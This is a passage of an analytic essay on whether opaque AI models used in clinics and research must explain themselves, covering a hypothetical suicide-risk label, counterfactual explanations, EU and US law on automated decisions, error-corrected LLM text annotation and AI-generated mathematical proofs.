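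Ploug and Holm contrast this with a much stricter standard, which requires a person to be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. No large transformer could meet that standard. They argue that contestability requires very little transparency in the computation and therefore does not reduce accuracy.

That is true of most of the list. A vendor can describe the training data and test results once and give the same document to every clinic. But "key inputs behind the output" means whatever led to this particular label, and no one can reliably identify that for a transformer. Since the model's own paragraph may not describe what produced the label, the clinic would have to test how changes to her note affect it or admit that it doesn't know.

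By 2025 Ploug and Holm expected less from explanation methods. They argue that a patient usually contests a diagnosis because something about her own case seems wrong, and that the information that would settle her doubt often has little to do with how the model works internally. She may want to know who developed the system and whether they have a conflict of interest, or why her neighbour, with the same symptoms, got a different diagnosis. A general explanation can still help when the patient combines it with something only she knows. In one of their examples, a patient learns that the model relies heavily on a certain feature, and knows that she never had the test that would supply it.

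### Three mistakes behind one label

What the outpatient needs to contest the label depends on what went wrong. Suppose someone copied a paragraph about another patient's recent overdose into her file. She would need to see the notes the model used, and would probably spot the error at once. A list of key inputs would save her from searching a year of notes, but she would not need to know how the model weighed them. The clinic could then correct the record and run the model again. If the label disappeared, the clinic would also have to withdraw the flag from the other departments.

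If the model misread "denies suicidal ideation", there is nothing in the file to correct. Someone has to test the model by changing the sentence. In an invented example, the clinic applies the label at a risk of 25% or more:

| Sentence in the note | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| "Denies suicidal ideation" | 31% |
| "Reports suicidal ideation" | 33% |
| Sentence deleted | 14% |

The middle row is stronger evidence of a mistake than the last, because the model gives almost the same score to a patient who has suicidal thoughts as to one who says she has none. The psychiatrist could take that result to the vendor without knowing anything about attention or layers. The last row alone would not prove a mistake, because a recorded denial could be a fair sign of risk, as in the word-count model.

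The template is the hardest of the three to challenge. Every sentence about the outpatient may be true, leaving her no error to point to. The clinic will rerun her note on an ordinary template only if someone already suspects the template.

A program that searches for counterfactual explanations doesn't need anyone to suspect anything, but it may never find the template either. Such programs usually look for the smallest change that alters the result:

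minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = "not high risk"

Here x is her note, x′ is an edited version, f is the model's label and d measures the size of the edit. Suppose d counts changed words. Deleting the five words about her overdose would remove the label, and so would replacing sixty words of headings and standard phrases from the template. The program reports the overdose because that edit is smaller. The report is true, and the psychiatrist would find it sensible and stop checking. Counting the whole template as a single change would solve the problem, but only a clinic already thinking about templates would know to do this.

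A counterfactual also does not show that the model was wrong to rely on the template, which may carry real information about the outpatient. To contest that reliance, she would need to know why the nurse chose the template and how often the model is wrong about other patients with the same one. If that error rate is high, removing her label is not enough, because the same mistake is in the files of patients who never complained.

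Comparing a patient with others can also help clinicians challenge a model directly. Güzey and colleagues studied models that detect serious illness in premature babies from vital signs and facts such as birth weight. They checked whether each baby's vital signs looked more like those of ill or healthy babies of the same sex and similar maturity, and identified cases that the models had misclassified. The study included only 48 babies and used no text data. A clinic could look for past patients whose histories resemble the outpatient's, although people may disagree about which histories are similar.

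### When care is scarce

Weekly visits take up a psychiatrist's time. If the clinic has room for only twenty patients, the outpatient's label may cost someone else a place. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, argue that explanation matters most in such cases, and that London was wrong to rank accuracy above it throughout medicine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

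1. When care is scarce, giving it to one patient can mean refusing another.
2. A fair allocation depends on how people reach the decision, as well as on the results.
3. A fair procedure is open about its grounds, leaves out irrelevant considerations and has someone who answers for it.
4. Nobody can check an unexplainable model for these things.

Fair allocation therefore requires explanation.

The main example is liver transplants. For about two decades, most countries have given priority to the patients most likely to die soon, usually with a score calculated from three blood measurements. Britain moved to a score with 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient. It is harder to follow, but a doctor can still work out how much each variable counts. Neural networks could better predict how long a transplanted liver will last, but they don't show how much each variable counts.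 Developers can leave out a patient's address or ethnicity, but a combination of clinical facts may still give the network the same information.

The fourth step is too strong. An auditor who can't explain a model can still compare how often it favours patients from different areas, or change one fact in a patient's file and rerun the model. These tests miss biases that no one thinks to look for, but so do many explanations. The argument is stronger as a claim about what people owe the patient who is refused. She may die because of the decision, and good average results across the waiting list are not a reason why she in particular should go without.

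That patient is also asking why another patient ranked higher. An explanation of her own score does not tell her this, and answering may mean revealing facts about the other patient. At the outpatient's clinic, the person with the strongest complaint may be someone who did not get the label and so missed out on weekly visits. That person is unlikely ever to complain, because clinics don't usually tell people about labels they did not receive.

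Rueda and colleagues concede that opacity matters less when a model only sets the order in which people get a bed and everyone eventually gets one. They also concede that people tend to choose accuracy over interpretability for scarce treatments when they cannot have both. Finally, they accept that a committee can use an opaque forecast and still give its own reasons for who receives a liver, because predicting an outcome is separate from deciding what to do.

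### Data protection law in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already links explanation to contestation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Such decisions may use health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and only with safeguards.

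Article 15 gives people access to their own data. For decisions covered by Article 22, it also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase required, until a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract provided the answer.

A mobile operator in Austria refused a contract to a woman the court calls CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet's only explanation was that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it gave her suggested very good credit, the opposite of the rating that had led to the refusal. An expert appointed by a Vienna court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave to each factor and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

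In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges reasoned that the right to contest a decision cannot fully serve its purpose unless people first understand the reasons for the decision, which is close to the argument's third premise.

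They also suggested that a national court could accept a counterfactual, an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For a language model, this is probably the most practical way to comply, since a clinic can produce one by rerunning a note with details changed. But if the clinic varies only facts about the outpatient, such as her sleep and her overdose, the counterfactual won't show the template's effect. The words "actually applied" set a stricter standard. If the template produced her label, the model's paragraph of reasons would not meet that standard, however clear and sensible.

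Dun & Bradstreet also claimed that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a company that makes such a claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores the expert wanted. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The ruling limits access opacity but not inference opacity.

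The outpatient may not be able to use the ruling. Her clinic's staff decide whether to phone her, and her psychiatrist arranges the visits, so these decisions are probably not "solely" automated. The flag appears without anyone's approval, so it is more likely to qualify, if its effects on her are serious enough. An organisation can't always avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision, because the same court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be the decision if others draw strongly on it. But a psychiatrist who openly disagrees with the label is not drawing strongly on it.

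Her ordinary rights of access and correction do not depend on any of this. She can ask for her notes and have false information corrected, which deals with the copied paragraph. Those rights would not be enough for the misread negation or the template. She might also have to wait. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that CK had not received enough information, but the judgment on what the company had to tell her came more than five years later.

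### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could fill part of this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on an AI system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article creates no right of appeal, so the first imaginary clinic could fully comply with it.

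The right also excludes much of medicine. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, explains that the right applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. That list includes systems for emergency patient triage and for pricing health insurance. Medical devices come under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety laws, and the law firm Reed Smith confirms that they remain there after this year's amendments. A diagnostic tool that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device therefore falls outside Article 86. The outpatient's label probably does too, if the clinic's software is a medical device and nobody uses it for emergency triage.

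The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of the Act on high-risk systems but kept the general start date of 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so formally it already applies. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that those sections contain the rules on which systems count as high-risk. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Until December 2027, an organisation could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. A court might disagree, since the article refers directly to the list in Annex III.

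Under the amended transitional rule, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if the design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private hospital that installs a triage model in 2027 and does not significantly change its design might therefore never owe its patients an explanation under Article 86.

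### Insurance denials in the United States

Patients with American health insurance can often appeal to the insurer and then ask for an independent external review, a process that Pendse and colleagues present as a model for chatbot companies. Two disputes over automation show how well such appeals protect people when few of them can see how a decision was made.

In November 2023, families of patients on private Medicare plans sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for post-hospital nursing care. The program estimates how long a patient will need such care by comparing her with past patients. Its publicly described inputs include age, diagnosis, living situation and physical function, which suggests that it works from structured data rather than free text. UnitedHealth says the program is a guide and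 does not make coverage decisions.

The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% appealed. For 10,000 denials, that would mean:

10,000 × 0.002 = 20 appeals, of which about 18 succeed

The other 9,980 denials would stand. Nobody can tell from these figures how many were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if even a tenth were, a process that corrects 18 decisions in 10,000 offers little protection. Many of these patients were old and ill, and some had to pay for care themselves while they waited. Knowing how nH Predict worked would not have given them the time or money to appeal.

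In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to go ahead. The contract claim relies on a statement in the plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. So the families could bring part of their challenge without explaining how the program works. They contest what Ploug and Holm call the division of labour.

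Medicare's own pilot, WISeR, scheduled to run in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031, makes that division explicit. Private companies use AI and other technology to review requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and some nerve stimulators, before Medicare pays for them, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse. The requests come with medical records, so the companies' systems may well process text, but Medicare's announcement did not require language models.

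The companies receive a share of the money that Medicare saves, so they earn more when they refuse more. A patient contesting a refusal has good reason to ask about that arrangement, which a full account of the software would not reveal. She and her doctor can also check the refusal against Medicare's published coverage rules, regardless of what the software did. The outpatient has no such rules to check her label against. The label is a prediction about her, and to dispute it she needs evidence about herself or about the model's mistakes, most of which only the clinic can collect.

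## Language models as research instruments

The research group that codes the clinic's records needs to know whether the labels as a whole are a sound measure. Nobody in the group will phone the outpatient, and one wrong label among thousands would hardly change the group's results. If the argument's third premise holds for researchers, they cannot judge the labels as a measure without reliable reasons for them. But scientists often test an instrument by comparing its readings with something they already know, and they can do this without knowing how the instrument works.

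### What a measuring instrument has to offer

Before psychologists trust a questionnaire, they check that it is valid (it measures what they want to measure) and reliable (it gives consistent results when only something irrelevant changes, such as the rater). They also need to know how large its errors are and whom they affect, and other researchers have to be able to repeat the measurement. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026) argues that text models seldom go through all these checks. Developers mostly test whether a model's labels match those of human coders.

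Studies have judged models against different standards. Of the 102 mental health studies that reviewers had collected by January 2023, 31 used clinicians' ratings as the standard of truth, 29 used patients' own reports and 26 used labels from other raters. A patient who feels hopeless may seem calm to her clinician, so a model could do well by one of these standards and badly by another. The reviewers also found that the studies were hard to reproduce and covered too few languages and populations.

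Agreement with an accepted standard is called criterion validity. A measure also needs content validity, which means that it covers the full range of ways in which people express something. Low and colleagues tested both on conversations from Crisis Text Line, a free American support service, where counsellors had labelled each conversation with issues such as self-harm or bullying. The researchers then checked whether each method recognised phrases that clinicians had unanimously rated as typical of an issue, such as "anorexia" for eating problems. These are average results across the issues:

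| Method | AUC on conversations | Typical phrases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to one typical phrase | 0.82 | 51% |
| Gemma 7B, a small language model | 0.82 | 91% |
| Gemma 2B, a smaller one | 0.61 | 92% |
| Clinicians' word list, trained on 4,000 conversations | 0.86 | 99% |

The first two methods matched the counsellors equally well, but one of them missed half of the obvious phrases. Even Gemma 7B recognised only 50% of the phrases for its worst issue. A model that answered "yes" to everything would score 100% on the phrase test, which may be why Gemma 2B did so well on it despite being little better than chance on the conversations. The word list's score of 99% is unsurprising because the phrases came from that list.

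Reliability is a particular problem for language models because the prompt is part of the instrument. Low and colleagues compare rewording a prompt to giving someone a second version of a questionnaire, and note that slight changes to the prompt can produce very different performance.

### How a coding error becomes a finding

Suppose the research group wants to know whether suicidal thoughts are more common among the clinic's evening patients than its daytime patients. Each service has 1,000 patients, and 20% of the patients in each actually report such thoughts. The model detects 95% of these patients. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other daytime patients and 10% of the other evening patients. The evening rate is higher because the evening nurses use the crisis template more often.

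measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

daytime: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 20.6%

evening: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 27.0%

The model is correct for 94% of the patients, yet the group would report a 6.4-point difference that does not exist. In a standard significance test, the probability of such a gap arising by chance would be less than one in 1,000. The same errors can hide a real difference. If the true shares were 28% in the daytime and 20% in the evening, the group would report 28.0% and 27.0%.

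Errors that are equally common in both groups do less damage. If the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f* are the same for everyone, then:

measured difference = (d − f) × true difference

If a model detects 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of other patients in both groups, a true difference of 8 percentage points between the groups shrinks to 7.4 but keeps its direction. A researcher therefore has to know which patients the errors affect, and overall accuracy does not show this. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns that results can be biased even when accuracy and agreement between raters are high.

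Because the model is opaque, the researchers have to compare its labels with those of human coders, separately for each service. If they could read the model's computation, they might notice the template before they started. Unlike the clinic, which would have to think of checking templates, the researchers know where to look, because the groups that matter most to a study are the ones it compares.

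Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a similar problem with 10,000 patient notes and a new antibiotic that caused more side effects than an older drug, with a true effect of 1.0 in log-odds. A coder that mislabelled 15% of the notes at random produced an estimate of 0.62. Two coders that were about 94% accurate produced estimates further from the true effect. One mostly missed side effects in patients on the new drug and produced 0.37, while the other mostly missed them in patients on the older drug and produced 1.43.

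Yang and Wang also found large differences with real texts. In a trial with 5,494 American schoolchildren, human raters had scored essays to test whether special reading lessons improved the children's writing, and their scores gave an effect of 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the same essays. All eight sets of scores showed that the lessons helped, but the estimated effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. Random scoring errors could explain some of the shrinkage, but they do not easily explain why scores from the model that agreed best with the human raters gave only a modest effect, while scores from one that agreed less well gave the largest. In a second study, on Russian state television, changing the model could reverse the conclusion. Results from some models matched the original finding that the coverage tended to credit officials for good economic news, while results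 from others suggested that it tended to blame them for bad news.

Errors do not always differ between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of people from different demographic groups. In two of three datasets, the model disagreed with every group about equally often. In the third, it disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black evaluators and with 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. These were groups of people judging texts, so the result does not show whether models code texts produced by different groups equally well, which researchers studying patients need to know.

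### Eighteen models and 2,361 hypotheses

The largest test of how these errors affect conclusions comes from Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They took 37 coding tasks from published social science, including survey answers, party manifestos and tweets, and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. This produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with the labels from every combination of model and prompt, and counted how often the conclusions differed:

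risk = (false positives + missed effects + reversed effects) / 2

The false positive rate is the share of errors among hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference. The other two error rates are shares of the hypotheses for which the labels did show a significant difference, so the formula gives both kinds of hypothesis equal weight.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Risk |
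|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Even the best model led to the wrong conclusion nearly a third of the time. When GPT-4o did detect a real effect, its estimate of the effect's size was within 10% of the true value in only 2.7% of cases. Even a task with a high F1 score of 0.93 had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. Error rates were highest for results close to the usual significance threshold, approaching 70%.

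"Hacking" in the title means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether deliberately or by accident. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of these choices produced one. The number of combinations makes this figure less alarming. Each task had at least 90, and 90 independent tests on pure noise would produce at least one false positive with a probability of 1 − 0.95^90, or about 99%. The 26% false-positive rate for a single, ordinary choice of model and prompt is more troubling, because a researcher can make that choice in good faith.

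Some features of the study may exaggerate the risk. Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, so a human result just short of significance and a model result just past it count as a disagreement. They report, however, that their estimates held up well when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. More than half of the hypotheses compare texts that contain a certain keyword with texts that do not, and a word such as "Trump" might itself affect how a model labels a tweet. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which human coders disagreed, which probably made the labeling task easier. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026. Larger models did better, but with diminishing returns. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama by only five percentage points.

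Baumann and colleagues also tried to predict when a model would lead to a wrong conclusion. They used the task, the model, its accuracy, two features of the prompt, the distance from the significance threshold and whether the original analysis had found a significant difference. Together, these factors explained only 15% of the variation. This supports the third premise to some extent, because a researcher who sees only the labels has little basis for guessing whether a particular result is sound.

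### What a human-coded sample can repair

The researcher does not have to guess if people code some of the texts as well. In the invented example, the group could draw 200 evening patients at random and have trained coders read their notes. The coders would find that the model had wrongly flagged about 8% of the patients and missed about 1%, so its figure was 7 points too high:

corrected share = model's share for all patients + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

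= 27% − 7% = 20%

The same procedure would lower the daytime figure from 20.6% to 20%, and the false difference would disappear. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two established families of such corrections, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. Researchers can use either without knowing why the model made its errors.

The correction makes the result less precise, because a different 200 patients would have given a slightly different correction. The standard error of the corrected evening figure is about 1.8 points, compared with about 2.5 points if the group used only the 200 human labels. The model has therefore helped, but far less than one might expect from 1,000 labels, and the group could easily miss a real difference of three points between the services.

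Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off. Corrections reduced false positives to around the intended 5%, but raised the share of missed or reversed effects by as much as 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. With 100 human-coded texts and no model, false positives were around 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk of error fell to about 20%, which was better on average than any method that used a model. The comparison favours human coders by design because the study counts their labels as correct.

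*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests that experts typically need to code only 5% to 10% of the texts. That share may be enough for a collection of 50,000 documents. For the clinic's 2,000 patients, it would mean as few as 50 from each service, and the precision of the correction depends mainly on the number coded rather than the percentage.

The third premise is therefore too strong for this kind of research. Researchers can use a random sample coded by people to judge and correct a model's labels without needing reasons from the model. This practice is less common than it should be. Baumann and colleagues found 85 papers that recommended language models for coding, and 48 of them disregarded validation.

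### When someone else owns the instrument

A human-coded sample measures the error rates of one version of a model. If the vendor changes the model behind the same name, those rates may change. If the vendor withdraws the model, nobody can run the study again. Yang and Wang cite earlier work on how volatile these commercial services are. The group could keep every label it received, which would let others repeat the statistical analysis but not the labelling.

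Vendors may also hide a model's chain of thought or show only a summary. This limits researchers less than it seems to, because even the full text might not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. Secret training data are a bigger problem. If the texts in a validation sample are on the internet with their human labels, a model may have learned the answers during training and will look more accurate than it would be on new texts. Low and colleagues avoided this in a second test by using Reddit posts written after the models' training ended. Baumann and colleagues chose tasks with publicly available labels, so some of their models may have seen the answers, and the real risk could then be higher than they report.

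Privacy limits what researchers can test. Low and colleagues sent only the public Reddit posts to GPT-4o and Gemini. They coded the crisis conversations with small downloadable models on their own secure computers, so their results do not show how well the larger models would code those conversations.

An open-weight model solves several of these problems. A group can store the parameters, the prompt and the software with its data, turn off random sampling, and let anyone repeat the coding, though small differences between computers may still change a few borderline labels. But repeating a measurement does not make it valid. The lowest and highest estimates in the school trial both came from open-weight models, Olmo-3-7B (0.19) and Gemma-3-27B (0.35). Other researchers could download both models and reproduce these estimates without learning which was closer to the truth or why they differed.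 Inference opacity remains, and tools such as sparse autoencoders remove only part of it.

Sometimes the explanation is what researchers want to find out. In another experiment, Low and colleagues used a readable model based on 49 known risk factors to predict which crisis conversations would end with a call to the emergency services. Mentions of lethal means, the police, depressed mood and anxiety characterised these conversations. A reader can object that someone who mentions the police may already have had contact with them that night, so the word might reflect an emergency response rather than predict one. An opaque model that made the same predictions would have produced no list of factors to report or dispute.

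### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics challenges the view that researchers need to see inside a model. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. When a model writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the ones before it. People then have to trust the checker, which they can inspect, and make sure that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask, but they don't need to know how the model found the proof.

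Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major problems, but object that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem usually brought new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that producing answers faster and faster, often with no proper write-up, will end this process.

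In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) tells a story that shows what the signatories want to protect. At about the age of 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes (1, 7, 19, 37), then the differences between those (6, 12, 18), and noticed that they rose in equal steps. He then discovered that if you keep taking differences of *n*th powers, they all eventually equal *n*!, the product of the whole numbers up to *n*. He failed to prove the theorem but learned a lot from trying, which a finished proof from a machine might not have taught him.

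Understanding also has practical value. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people cannot simply request the answers they need, because without understanding they cannot work out what to ask. Similarly, if the clinic's researchers know only that a model's scores predict suicide attempts, they have little to help them decide what to study next.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the objections to look weaker over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and that the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians may have to work as a community to interpret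 what an AI system produces, as they have done with long human proofs.

Neither side's case depends much on the model's opacity. A proof contains the reasons why the theorem is true, even if nobody knows how the model found them, and mathematicians can study those reasons. A long, awkward proof or a lack of time and people may stop them. A risk score contains no such reasons, so studying it further will not make it easier to understand.

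Access opacity still matters to mathematicians who want to build on the methods. According to Scientific American, Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its model AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but more than a year passed before a journal published an account of how it worked.

### Results that need no trust in the model

Most research outputs fall somewhere between a formal proof and a risk score. What matters is how much a person can check using only the output and the material it came from:

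| Output | What people can check without the model | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step, with a proof checker | Whether the theorem answers the intended question |
| Program for a statistical analysis | The code, and its results on data with a known answer | Cases that nobody tested |
| Quotation from a therapy transcript | Whether the patient said it | Whether she said the opposite elsewhere |
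| Code for a survey answer | Whether the category fits the answer | Errors in answers that nobody rereads |
| Summary of 500 interviews | Individual statements in the summary | What the summary leaves out |
| Prediction of a suicide attempt | How often such predictions come true | Whether this one was justified |

The clinic's research group can move its own work up this table by asking the model questions that a coder can check against the note. If the group asks whether a note reports suicidal thoughts, a coder can read the note and check the answer. The outpatient's note states that she denies them, so a coder would mark "yes" as wrong. If the group uses the label "high risk" instead, a coder can't confirm or refute it from the note, and the researchers have to wait and see how many patients with that label attempt suicide.

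Neither method necessarily corrects the outpatient's own entry. A statistical correction adjusts the total for the evening service but leaves each patient's label unchanged. The error does no harm while the data stay in the study, but if the group returned its file to the clinic, she would still be listed as high-risk.

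## What transparency would have to provide

The research group can estimate its model's errors from a few hundred hand-coded notes. The outpatient needs to know whether her own label is wrong and who can remove it, and she can't learn either from that sample. Before her next visit, her psychiatrist has to decide how seriously to take the label. A demand for transparency is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who should be able to do what with the information.

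Here, transparency means information that lets a particular person do a particular thing. Disclosure means releasing information, whether or not anyone can use it. A vendor that publishes every parameter of its model discloses a great deal, but the outpatient can do no more than before. A message on the psychiatrist's screen that two of the last six notes failed to load gives the psychiatrist a reason to doubt the label, even though it discloses almost nothing about the model.

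### What each person needs to know

| Person | Question | Information that answers it | Who holds it | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Do the errors differ between the groups I compare? | A human-coded sample from each group | The research group | Yes, if someone pays for the coding |
| Researcher | Can others repeat the measurement? | Model version, prompt and settings | The group and the vendor | Yes for open-weight models; otherwise it depends on the vendor |
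| Clinician | How often is the output right for patients like mine? | Test results for similar patients | The clinic and the vendor | Yes, but imprecise for small groups |
| Clinician | What did the model have to work with? | The notes it received, and any that were missing | The clinic | Yes |
| Clinician | What supports the advice? | Sources, with the relevant passages | The vendor | Yes for treatment advice; rarely for a risk label |
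| Clinician | How uncertain is the output? | A probability that someone has checked against outcomes | The vendor and the clinic | Partly |
| Patient | What does the label mean for me? | What it predicts, how often it is right, what happens next | The clinic | Yes |
| Patient | Who can correct it? | A named person with authority to do so, and a deadline | The clinic | Yes |
| Patient | Why did I get it? | A faithful account of what produced the label | Nobody | No, though rerunning the note can answer part of it |

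Only the last question requires overcoming inference opacity. Answering the others takes testing, record-keeping or a staff member with the right authority, and a clinic could organise most of that this year.

The more narrowly a psychiatrist defines "patients like mine", the fewer patients there are to count and the less precise the estimated rate. Suppose 80 of 1,000 labelled patients attempted suicide within a year. That is a rate of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 10%. If the psychiatrist counts only women in their forties with recurrent depression, there may be 50 patients, four of whom attempted suicide. The rate is still 8%, but the interval widens to about 3% to 19%. The clinic should give the psychiatrist both estimates with their intervals, since neither is clearly the better guide.

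Some of the information in the table, such as the model's version and overall accuracy, is the same for every patient. Other information, such as a missing note or a cited passage, changes from one output to the next. The information that stays the same can help a hospital decide whether to buy a model. It cannot by itself help a psychiatrist tell a good label from a bad one, because it is the same for both. It becomes useful in a consultation only when the psychiatrist combines it with something about the patient. For example, the fact that the developers tested the model only on adults matters when the patient is 16.

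### FDA's test for clinical software

American law excludes software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then does not regulate it as one. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with medical information, and it must support clinicians' decisions without directing them. It must also let clinicians "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding FDA guidance from 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets this last condition, which it calls Criterion 4.

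FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians:

- which clinicians and patients the software is for
- what medical information it uses, how to obtain that information and why it is relevant
- in plain language, how they built and tested the software, including the general method, the data, the results of clinical studies and any groups for which performance is untested or varies widely
- for the patient in question, the relevant facts and any gaps, such as missing or corrupted data

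Developers should provide this background even if the software is complex or proprietary. They should also put the most useful information first, to avoid overloading the reader. Together these recommendations cover most of the clinician's questions in the table.

Whether a language model can pass depends on what "basis" means, and FDA's examples support two readings. In one example, software searches a database of clinical studies and ranks treatments for depression. It fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. Very similar software for cancer drugs passes because it does both. In this pair of examples, the basis is the evidence for the recommendation, which a doctor can read without knowing how the software ranked the drugs. A language model could pass by showing the guideline passages that support its advice, as the dermatology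 assistant CORA does.

Another example is software, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests what to do after a mammogram. It fails partly because clinicians cannot see which information it took from the patient's record and cannot understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Here the basis includes what led the software to its output, which nobody can reliably provide for a transformer. A vendor could have the model generate a paragraph naming the key variables, but FDA describes no test of whether those variables influenced the output, so a plausible explanation might satisfy the agency.

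Software for urgent decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can also lead people to miss a problem that the software did not flag. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply if the same software predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that FDA has still not defined which decisions are time-critical.

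The outpatient's label would probably fail the test, because it cites no source and the clinic uses it to decide the same morning whether to phone her. But the test depends on the software's intended use, so a vendor could present the label as a forecast for the coming year while clinics use it as an alarm.

Software that fails the test can still be sold, but it counts as a device, and FDA can first require evidence that it is safe and effective. The law thus treats testing as a substitute for reasons when clinicians cannot review the reasons themselves, much as London does. This is sensible for urgent care, provided that FDA reviews the evidence.

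Criterion 4 does not help patients who use software on their own. Software that gives recommendations to patients or carers counts as a device, though under other policies FDA chooses not to regulate some of it. The guidance mentions AI only as one possible method and never mentions language models. FDA may address them separately, since *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August on the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care.

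### Model cards in health records

The other American rule, HTI-1, covers electronic health records. Hospitals need federally certified record software to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to provide a label, often called a model card, for any predictive tool they supply with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the label's 31 items, which include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, and how well it performs. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

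DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that the rule applies regardless of a tool's risk level. It probably also covers language models that a certified developer supplies to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*. The clinic's suicide-risk model would need a card if it came with the record software, but not if the clinic bought it from another company.

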